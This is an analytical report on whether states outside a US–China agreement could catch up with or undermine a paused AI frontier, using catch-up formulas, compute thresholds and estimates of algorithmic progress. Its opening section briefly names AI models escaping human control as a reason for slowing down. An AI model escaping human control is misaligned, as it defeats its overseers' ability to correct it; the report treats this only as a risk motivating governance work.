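# Could Non-Frontier States Break a Coordinated Slowdown of Frontier AI Development?

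## What would a coordinated slowdown be, and who would be outside it?

A coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development is an agreement between states to limit how fast the most capable AI models improve. The frontier is the most capable models at a given time. A pause is the strictest kind of slowdown, in which research aimed at greater capability stops. Most discussion concerns the United States and China, the two frontier states, because the leading developers are headquartered there. Every other country is a non-frontier state in this report, whether or not it signs. The signatories form the coalition, and a holdout is a state that refuses to join, or joins and later leaves.

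People who favour a slowdown mostly want time to learn how to make models reliably do what their developers intend (researchers call this alignment), and to test models before they become dangerous in the wrong hands or escape human control. The usual objection is that whoever carries on will overtake whoever stops. The United States and China can each raise this objection about the other. Once both have signed a slowdown agreement, the concern is that they could be overtaken by one of some 190 other countries, most of whose governments have never trained a large model.

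### Making and running a frontier model

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk that AI causes human extinction.

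Developers set the weights by training. A program feeds the model text, code and other data, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this across an enormous body of data. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. In a second stage, developers refine the model by showing it examples of good answers, or by setting it problems and reinforcing the attempts that pass a check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers don't write the finished model's behaviour down as rules, and nobody can yet work it out from the weights with much confidence.

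Inference means running the finished model for users, with its weights fixed. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so a data center that answers users' questions can look much like one that trains a successor model. Scher and colleagues therefore begin their monitoring scheme by distinguishing inference from training.

Progress at the frontier depends on chips, algorithms, data and researchers, some of which cross borders much more easily than others. Chips are physical and expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each. At that price, a cluster of 10,000 would cost over $300 million, excluding the building and electricity. Algorithms spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Better algorithms and data also let a developer reach the same capability with less computing,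 so a limit on chips alone becomes less effective each year. A trained model's weights are the easiest to move. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model without repeating the training, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A developer without the weights can still train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

### The main proposals

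The mildest of the main proposals is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed in late July 2026 by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated" refers to AI systems that do the research behind the next AI systems. The letter itself sets no limit and leaves open which states would take part.

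*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how such limits might work if the US government began with its own companies. The strictest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing on serving outside users. A looser rule would reserve perhaps 70 per cent of computing for users and 25 per cent for safety work, with the code and results of that work made public. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. A pause would hold the US frontier still while outsiders tried to catch up, whereas the other two rules would only slow its advance.

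Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought the idea to a wider public. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify it. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Connor Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview. By pacing, Amodei meant allowing time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it while training continues. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would add "speed limits" on AI systems improving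 their successors. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. US controls on chip exports to China would stay. The plan assumes that the United States can slow down and keep its lead. Amodei says little in either outline about a third country that declines to take part.

MIRI's draft treaty goes furthest. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft would set numerical caps, in FLOP, on training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. The coalition would locate the world's AI chips, keep large groups of them in monitored buildings and track new ones as they leave the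 factory. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit states with particular leverage over AI development.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that a halt must extend to all countries, and they expect a coalition that includes both powers to attract nearly all of them. The inducements are the two powers' influence, security benefits and access to computing for permitted uses, backed by sanctions and stronger measures. The researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their expectation that other states would join also rests partly on the two powers' present lead in AI, which may not last.

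*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by Lifland and Halstead's group, the AI Futures Project, is a scenario offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They first declare their computing infrastructure, and all new training runs worldwide stop. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint regulation, and companies must disclose their algorithms. Model weights stay secret because a covert project could use them to race ahead.

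Plan A applies to the whole world, but its scenario centres on the United States and China, and other states mostly follow. Some have a part in enforcement, however. China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. Each owner is expected to destroy its chips before letting the other side take them. The group also considered a longer, complete pause, and judged that even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. In the discussion under the group's announcement, one reader objected that Plan A does too little to stop researchers from publishing a far more efficient algorithm that could run on modest hardware. The group replied that the plan includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. If the objection is right, a state would need far fewer chips to threaten the agreement.

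### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement to slow AI development. Beijing's first public response to the September calls was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Beijing placed the calls in a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, so this reaction is weak evidence of how China would answer an offer binding both sides equally. President Donald Trump also rejected the calls, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there.

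The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Trump has also said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came "without a commitment to slow AI development". A week after the speech, public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'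 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the same talks Trump argued against rules that might hold back innovation, while Xi wanted people to keep control of AI.

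The most definite result concerned military use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That restricts a use of AI but not the training of stronger models.

In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. The more ambitious proposals would all have the US and China oversee chips together, but the US is currently trying to keep the best chips from China. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi will next meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

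### Four groups of outsiders

Non-frontier states differ so much that no single answer describes what they could all do, but four groups cover the cases that matter to a slowdown.

| Group | What it brings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts of large data centres | Chips on its own soil, often the property of foreign companies | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia |
| States with their own model developers | Researchers, algorithms and experience of training | France, Canada |
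| Supplier states | A step in making AI chips that others cannot replace soon | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan |
| Isolated or sanctioned states | Few advanced chips, and less trade left to lose | North Korea, Iran |

The groups overlap. South Korea makes the memory that AI chips depend on and has its own developers. The Emirates host large data centres and train models there. Russia has developers and is under sanctions.

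A host state can have many chips and still depend on a foreign owner for software, spare parts and the next generation of hardware. A state with developers may have people who know how to train a large model but too little computing power to do it at the frontier. Supplier states matter more as coalition members than as potential racers, since a coalition that wants to track every new chip needs the cooperation of the places where companies make them. The isolated states have the weakest means to race, but threats of further sanctions are also least likely to move them.

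### Three ways a slowdown could break

An outsider could pass the frozen frontier. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that the next closest actor would undermine a US–China agreement without global enforcement, "likely in a couple of years". They add that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence, so their estimates cover only how soon an outsider would catch up. Going further would be harder, because a follower can copy its way towards the leader's position but must then do its own research. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil from and less to steal. The same should hold for a third country that relies on either power's models, so it would close the gap more slowly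 than its record in a fast-moving race suggests.

In the second route, a participant could hide forbidden work on the territory of an outsider that has no AI ambitions of its own. An American or Chinese developer, with or without its government's knowledge, might rent a data centre in a country that admits no inspectors, or ship chips there through a front company. The developer would bring the expertise, and the host would only have to provide a building and electricity and refuse to answer questions. Under the MIRI draft, coalition members' intelligence services and police would search for chips, but in a holdout's territory the coalition would have only the intelligence services. The November rules on rented computing show that Washington already regards foreign data centres as a gap in its chip controls, although the rules are meant to hold China back, not to enforce a shared limit.

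Fear alone might be enough for the third. If participants believe that an outsider is gaining on them, they may quit before it catches up, and each departure gives the remaining members another reason to leave. Martin describes the AI companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither of two rivals will slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Two governments inside an agreement would have the same worry about each other, and an outsider adds a competitor that has given no assurance at all. A government that wanted to leave anyway could also use the outsider as an excuse.

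How much a holdout alarms the participants depends partly on what they thought they were signing. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues use two different standards. They write in one passage that a halt "must extend to all countries", but in another they expect the coalition either to bring other potential developers in or to suppress their work enough that it poses no threat. A government that holds to the first standard has grounds to leave as soon as one state with a few thousand chips refuses to sign. Under the second, it could stay if it knew roughly what that state was doing with its chips.

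## How soon could an outsider catch up with a paused frontier?

A follower would catch up with a paused frontier more slowly than its lag in a moving race suggests, because it would gradually run out of things to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much this would slow the follower. Gan's main subject is whether two rival powers could keep up a pause, but the account of catching up applies to any follower.

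### How the model works

In the model, a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of progress, a, each month. Diffusion, meaning whatever it picks up from the leader, closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap, G, so the follower gains less from copying as the gap narrows.

Suppose the leader halts. The gap then shrinks by a + dG each month. The first term stays the same, while the second gets smaller as the gap does. Solving for the month in which the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

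T = (1/d) ln(1 + dG/a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a follower was six months behind the frontier and keeping pace with it before the halt. Measured in months of frontier progress, both sides were moving at a speed of 1. If the follower's own research supplied a fifth of that speed (a = 0.2) and diffusion supplied the rest, d is about 0.13. After the halt, the follower covers the first half of the gap in just under four months. By then its speed has dropped to 0.6 and keeps falling towards 0.2, so the second half takes a little over eight months. The whole catch-up takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

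Gan shows that the ratio of catch-up time to lead depends only on the size of diffusion relative to the follower's own research when the halt begins. Without diffusion, a follower moving at constant speed would need exactly as long as its lag to catch up. The more it had relied on copying, the longer it would take.

In Gan's full calibration, the follower's own research speeds up as computing grows and as better models help with the work. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and catches up in 12 months. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from Lifland and colleagues, who put the US lead over China at four to eight months and judged that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then solved for the amount of diffusion that would make both true, so only the 81 per cent is a result,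 and the model isn't independent evidence that China would need a year. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. In the constant-speed version, catching up in 12 months would imply that diffusion supplied 94 per cent of progress if the lead were four months, and 58 per cent if it were eight.

Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress really comes from diffusion, and the public evidence is mixed. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities, which suggests copying on a large scale. But when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and nearly closed the gap with American models, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said he didn't think distillation could explain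 how good it was. If Ball is right, the estimate of a year is too long. Gan's follower catches up in 7.6 months if diffusion accounts for 41 per cent of its initial progress, in six months if there is no diffusion, and in 4.4 months if there is no diffusion and it has as much computing as the leader.

China has far more chips, developers and researchers than any mid-sized state, so neither the 12 months nor the shorter figures apply to one. But Gan's calibration gives the follower very little research capacity of its own. At the same level of capability, its research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing only doubles research speed, so 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing would be enough to reach that speed, and a rich mid-sized country might have that much. Such a country would differ from Gan's follower mainly in starting much further behind.

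Gan also tests three ways to hold a follower back, none of which gains the leader more than three months. Halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better security around algorithms, raises catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The other two represent restrictions on hardware. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. These results don't justify preferring algorithmic security to chip controls, because the cuts differ in size and Gan doesn't estimate their costs.

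### A state eighteen months behind

Gan gives no figures for a third country, but the formula also applies to one. The values in this example are illustrative and not Gan's. Suppose a mid-sized state is 18 months behind (G = 18), diffusion closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month (d = 0.1, close to the 10.6 per cent in Gan's calibration), and the state's own research runs at a twentieth of the frontier's former speed (a = 0.05). By Gan's rule, that research speed would require about 0.25 per cent of the leader's research computing. The state would reach the frozen frontier in about 36 months.

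Quadrupling the outsider's own research from 0.05 to 0.2, which would require about 4 per cent of the leader's computing, shortens the catch-up time to 23 months. Keeping the outsider's own research at 0.05 and halving diffusion from 0.1 to 0.05 lengthens it to 59 months.

The slower estimate fits a stable lag better. If the state stayed 18 months behind while the frontier was moving, its own research and diffusion together must have produced one month of progress per month. With a at 0.05, d must then be about 0.053, which gives a catch-up time of 57 months. If d were 0.1, the state would have been moving at nearly twice the frontier's speed and closing the gap well before any pause. For a state with a at 0.2, the same correction raises the catch-up time from 23 months to 36. So a country whose lag has held steady at 18 months would probably need three to five years to catch up, provided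 its own research doesn't speed up.

Once the state reaches the frozen frontier, it can advance only as fast as its own research allows. At a constant speed of 0.05, it would take ten years to make the next six months' worth of frontier progress, and at 0.2 it would take two and a half years.

The leader could also restart. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. Less than four months after restarting, the leader still becomes the first to reach the model's final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan points out that a temporary lead could still be decisive if the follower found a way to use it.

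A large gap also changes which controls matter most. For Gan's follower, cutting either diffusion or its own research by 10 per cent delays catching up by about 0.6 months. For the state with a steady 18-month lag and a at 0.05, the same cut in diffusion adds about four months and the cut in own research about two, so secrecy delays it more. Once the state has caught up, secrecy has no further effect, and only limits on its own research, such as chip controls, still slow it down.

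Published weights would give an outsider a better start. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. A state that began from one of those models would cut its gap from 18 months to four. But with a at 0.05 and d at 0.1, its catch-up time would only fall from 36 months to 22, because the last part of the gap is the slowest to close.

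### More computing and faster research

The weakest assumption behind the ten-year figure is that the follower's own research stays at the same speed. Gan assumes that computing doubles every six months, so that research speed doubles every year, and that this growth continues during a pause. Under these assumptions, a follower that waits before breaking out needs less time to catch up, even though the gap hasn't changed. It would need 12 months if it broke out at the start of a pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

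The formula can take in this growth. If own research grows at a monthly rate g, the catch-up time becomes ln(1 + (d + g)G/a) / (d + g). Doubling every year makes g about 0.058. Applied to the mid-sized state, it changes the picture a good deal:

| Own research (a) | Diffusion (d) | Months to reach the frozen frontier | Further months for the next six months' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, constant | 0.1 | 36 | 120 |
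| 0.2, constant | 0.1 | 23 | 30 |
| 0.05, constant | 0.05 | 59 | 120 |
| 0.05, doubling every year | 0.1 | 26 | 16 |
| 0.05, doubling every year | 0.05 | 34 | 12 |

If its research computing keeps growing, even the weak state is half a year past the frozen frontier within four years. Computing that doubles every six months grows 128-fold in three and a half years, so a state that began with 0.25 per cent of the leader's research computing would end up with almost a third of what the leader had when the pause began. It could hardly get that many chips in secret or without willing suppliers. MIRI's technical governance team, in a post on countries outside its proposed agreement, expects computing to shrink in a state under chip controls, because chips wear out and become obsolete. Assuming that a state's own research stays constant may therefore overstate the progress of one cut off from new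 chips, but it greatly understates the progress of one that can still buy or rent them freely.

Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, argues that algorithmic research is harder to monitor and prevent than access to computing power. He adds that computing power outside a slowdown benefits from this research only if whoever holds it has access to frontier algorithms. The estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a threefold yearly fall in the operations needed for a given capability, describes years when the leading companies were all working on the problem. If those companies stopped, or kept their results secret, a small state outside the slowdown would have to find most of the improvements itself.

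An outsider might get lucky and find a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), was worth about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. An outsider with an average speed of 0.05 could make little progress for years and then one large jump, and a coalition might have little warning of it.

AI systems that do research could matter more than luck. In Gan's model, the same amount of computing produces progress ten times as fast at the last milestone, when AI surpasses human scientists, as at the first, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. A follower would gain some of that speed as its models improved, but how much would depend on where the leaders had stopped. If they paused before AI could do most research, an outsider that caught up would still rely largely on its human researchers.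 If they paused later, it would also have automated researchers, limited by the chips available to run them. A tenfold gain would raise the outsider's own research from 0.05 to 0.5 and cut the ten years to one. This is a strong reason for the participants to pause early if they intend to pause.

### Researchers who emigrate

Experienced people know things that don't appear in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from going wrong. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could advance the frontier. MIRI's post argues that if even a few of them moved to a country outside the agreement, projects there would gain disproportionately. The post gives no migration figures, so its argument rests on how scarce these people are, not on evidence that they are moving.

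Former Google and Meta researchers have already founded AI developers outside the United States and China. Arthur Mensch of Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta AI founded Mistral, the leading French developer, in May 2023, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). In Japan, former Google researchers started Sakana, according to Axios. Sakana says its Fugu Ultra system can match Anthropic's Mythos, but the system uses American labs' work as interchangeable parts, so it depends on those labs continuing to provide access.

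Mistral's later record suggests that knowledge alone doesn't keep a developer near the frontier. The founders' experience helped them start quickly, but they then had to keep up with much richer rivals. In 2026 the think tank CEPA ranked Mistral mid-tier at best, found no European model near the top of the leaderboards, and noted that Europe still depends on large American cloud companies for computing.

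Emigration would be more dangerous during a pause than Mistral's record implies, because Mistral had to keep up with a moving frontier. A departing researcher's knowledge normally goes out of date within months, but if the frontier stands still, it stays current long enough for the new employer to use all of it. A pause would also leave many researchers unable to do the work they were hired for, and some would probably look for a country that allowed it. To prevent this, MIRI proposes making it illegal for citizens of coalition members to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and paying former AI developers to do safer research instead.

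In the formula, emigrants can raise both d and a. Their knowledge of what the leading companies have already done counts as diffusion. If it doubled d from 0.05 to 0.1, the mid-sized state's catch-up time would drop from 59 months to 36. Their skill at finding new results raises a, and keeps helping after the state has passed the frontier. Some of that skill can also come from a state's own researchers. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI (2026), though both countries are small and their totals are modest. Experienced staff still need chips to test their ideas, so a few dozen arrivals would help a state with a large data centre much more than one without.

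### What MIRI's estimates assume

MIRI has published two estimates for countries other than China that seem to conflict. Scher and colleagues give the next closest actor a "couple of years". According to MIRI's post, a compute-poor state would need "many years of research" before better algorithms could cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing.

For the first, Scher and colleagues cite only the country section of Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which they consulted in October 2025. The November 2026 version of that section charts model scores by country over time. It shows how far behind each country's best models are, but doesn't forecast how long any country would take to catch up with a paused frontier. MIRI seems to have treated the lag as the catch-up time. MIRI's figure for China, about six months, also matches the raw lead that Lifland and colleagues estimate, and they expect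 catching up to take about twice as long.

If the next country really were a steady two years behind, the constant-speed formula implies that it would take about four years to catch up with own research set at 0.2, and more than six with it set at 0.05. Catching up in a couple of years is possible, but only for a state that diffusion helps unusually fast, or one whose computing keeps growing while the two powers' computing does not.

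The post's "many years" is for a state without that computing, which would have to invent ways around the shortage. The post gives no calculation for this estimate either, but the estimate is consistent with the constant-speed example, in which a weak state takes three to five years to catch up and another ten to get half a year ahead. Much of the difference between the two estimates therefore comes from their assumptions about chips. Scher and colleagues assume that nobody stops the outsider from getting them, while the post assumes that the coalition does.

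## How much computing does a dangerous model need, and can a threshold hold?

How soon a holdout becomes a threat depends on how many chips it has and how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model. Nobody knows how much that is. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft treaty therefore uses compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a rule applies. A holdout would ignore the rule, but the coalition would still need a threshold to decide how many chips it could safely let a holdout have.

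Computing is easier to limit than algorithms or weights, because chips are physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that large data centres are relatively easy to monitor, and that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. These advantages last only as long as training a dangerous model takes a lot of computing.

### From chips to training runs

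The size of a training run is a simple product:

training FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. Chips lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from each other. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Scher and colleagues use as their standard, so at 40 per cent utilisation it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴.

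At that speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. A thousand chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and 100,000 reach 10²⁶ in the same time. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days and two years for 16 chips because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. They call these assumptions optimistic but realistic, so a coalition shouldn't count on having five years.

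### What each threshold was for

The main thresholds span four orders of magnitude, largely because their drafters wanted different things from them.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule above it | Time to reach it with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² (MIRI draft) | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it | 7 hours |
| 10²³ (MIRI draft) | Ban on further training of models older than the agreement | 3 days |
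| 10²⁴ (MIRI draft) | Ban on training runs, with a few exceptions | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | Developer must assess and reduce serious risks | 9.5 months |
| 10²⁶ (US executive order, revoked) | Developer had to report to the government | 8 years |

The MIRI draft is the only one of the three that is meant to prevent models from being built. It also bans clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Its training thresholds fit that limit, since an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could cross the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the ban. The draft has a separate cap of 10²³ on refining existing models because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. Sixteen H100s could reach that cap in about six months, so the chip limit gives much less protection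 against someone refining a published model than against someone training a new one.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both rules let developers go ahead, so their drafters had less reason to leave a wide margin of safety than if they had been writing a ban.

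Several well-known models fall between the MIRI ban and the EU threshold. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. R1 seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, and neither the European nor the American threshold would have covered it. A state with 1,000 H100s could match R1's training compute in under four months, though it would also need compute for the experiments that come before a successful run.

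Training compute doesn't reliably predict which frontier models are more capable either. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on training a smaller model further.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

If better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, a model that needs C₀ FLOP today will need

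C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

after t years. Suppose a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which would occupy 160,000 H100s for 90 days. At r = 3 the requirement falls to 10²⁴, the MIRI ban, in 5.7 years. At r = 10 it takes 2.7 years.

| r | H100s needed for a 90-day run two years from now | Years until the run needs only 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 H100s could do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
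| 3 | 18,000 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 64 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The starting figure is only an example, and the last row assumes a pace that could hardly last. But the difference between 3 and 10 would change the coalition's task. At 3, only a holdout with a very large data centre could be dangerous for two years, while at 10 the coalition would have to worry about clusters of 1,600 chips by the end of that time.

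The MIRI thresholds have already lost some of their margin. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they expected models below it to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and because it left some room for algorithms to improve. If r is 3, a run of that size in December 2026 would match an August 2025 run of about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly the size of DeepSeek-R1's. If r is 10, it would match a run of 2 × 10²⁵.

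A fixed cap on training compute also lets the coalition's own members keep improving their models, because data and algorithms go on getting better, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score, on which the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year. With training compute held constant, the score would still rise by around 0.3 units a year, though the estimates run from 0.1 to 0.5. On the central figures, a cap with no other restrictions would cut the pace of progress by a little under half.

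### How large is r?

Most discussions start from r = 3, the figure Scher and colleagues use. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the refinement that follows pre-training. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median line shows a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by judgement gives 60-fold. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year,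 with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at 6 by a different method. It estimates how much capability increases with extra computing within a family of models that share the same training recipe, then attributes the rest of the frontier's improvement to better methods. It had enough data for only three families, all generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation gives r = 4 and the third gives 20, so the estimate depends heavily on which family is used.

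Ho reviewed this evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and he warned that it might change for trivial reasons. He also reported an objection to his 2024 study, which assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Without that assumption, growth might be up to nine times slower.

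*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5- to 7.5-fold. Tadepalli wants to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so the figure mainly reflects the computing needed to run a model rather than train one. It is the newest of these estimates but not the best for a training threshold.

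MIRI's catch-up measure best fits a holdout's situation, because it tracks how quickly others can reproduce a capability that already exists. But some of that speed comes from distillation, which would help less once frontier models stopped improving. It seems reasonable to assume an r of 3 to 10 for the first year or two, and a lower r after that unless the holdout does a great deal of its own research.

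The price of using AI has fallen even faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a finished model, not of training one, and it drops when chips get cheaper or companies cut their profit margins, even if training methods stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds that prices for a given performance fall 5- to 10-fold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which quotes the study, the fall is only about 3-fold after restricting the comparison to open models and allowing for cheaper hardware. Cheap models help a holdout use AI, but a 13-fold fall in their price doesn't mean that it can train one with a thirteenth of the chips.

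### Does progress depend on large experiments?

All these estimates assume r is the same for everyone. It may be much smaller for a state with few chips, because some improvements save more computing in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the computing needed at 10¹⁵ FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10²⁵.

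In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern components from small language models and measured how much more computing the models then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, these components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10. Other improvements from the literature added less than another factor of 10, so the total saving was less than 100-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

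Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more at larger scale. The transformer replaced an older network design, the LSTM, and developers found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones.

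If these results are right, a limit on computing would also slow algorithmic progress, because much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of inventions came from using a few of them at ever larger scale. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply an r of only 2.2 at 10²³ FLOP. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments stayed below 10¹⁸ FLOP and the figure for 10²³ extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude.

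This result also has less bearing on a holdout than it may first appear, because a state with 1,000 H100s can train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. That is above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues find the large gains, so the state already has the full benefit of the transformer. It would struggle to discover the next improvement of that kind if the gains appeared only in runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Researchers also disagree about how much computing it takes to discover new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a 2025 study from MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models and concluded that developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100s. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing to develop and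 validate. These findings can both be true, because the first study counts innovations and the second looks at the most valuable ones. The Chicago team's paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), concludes that models would keep improving if computing stopped growing, but with smaller gains.

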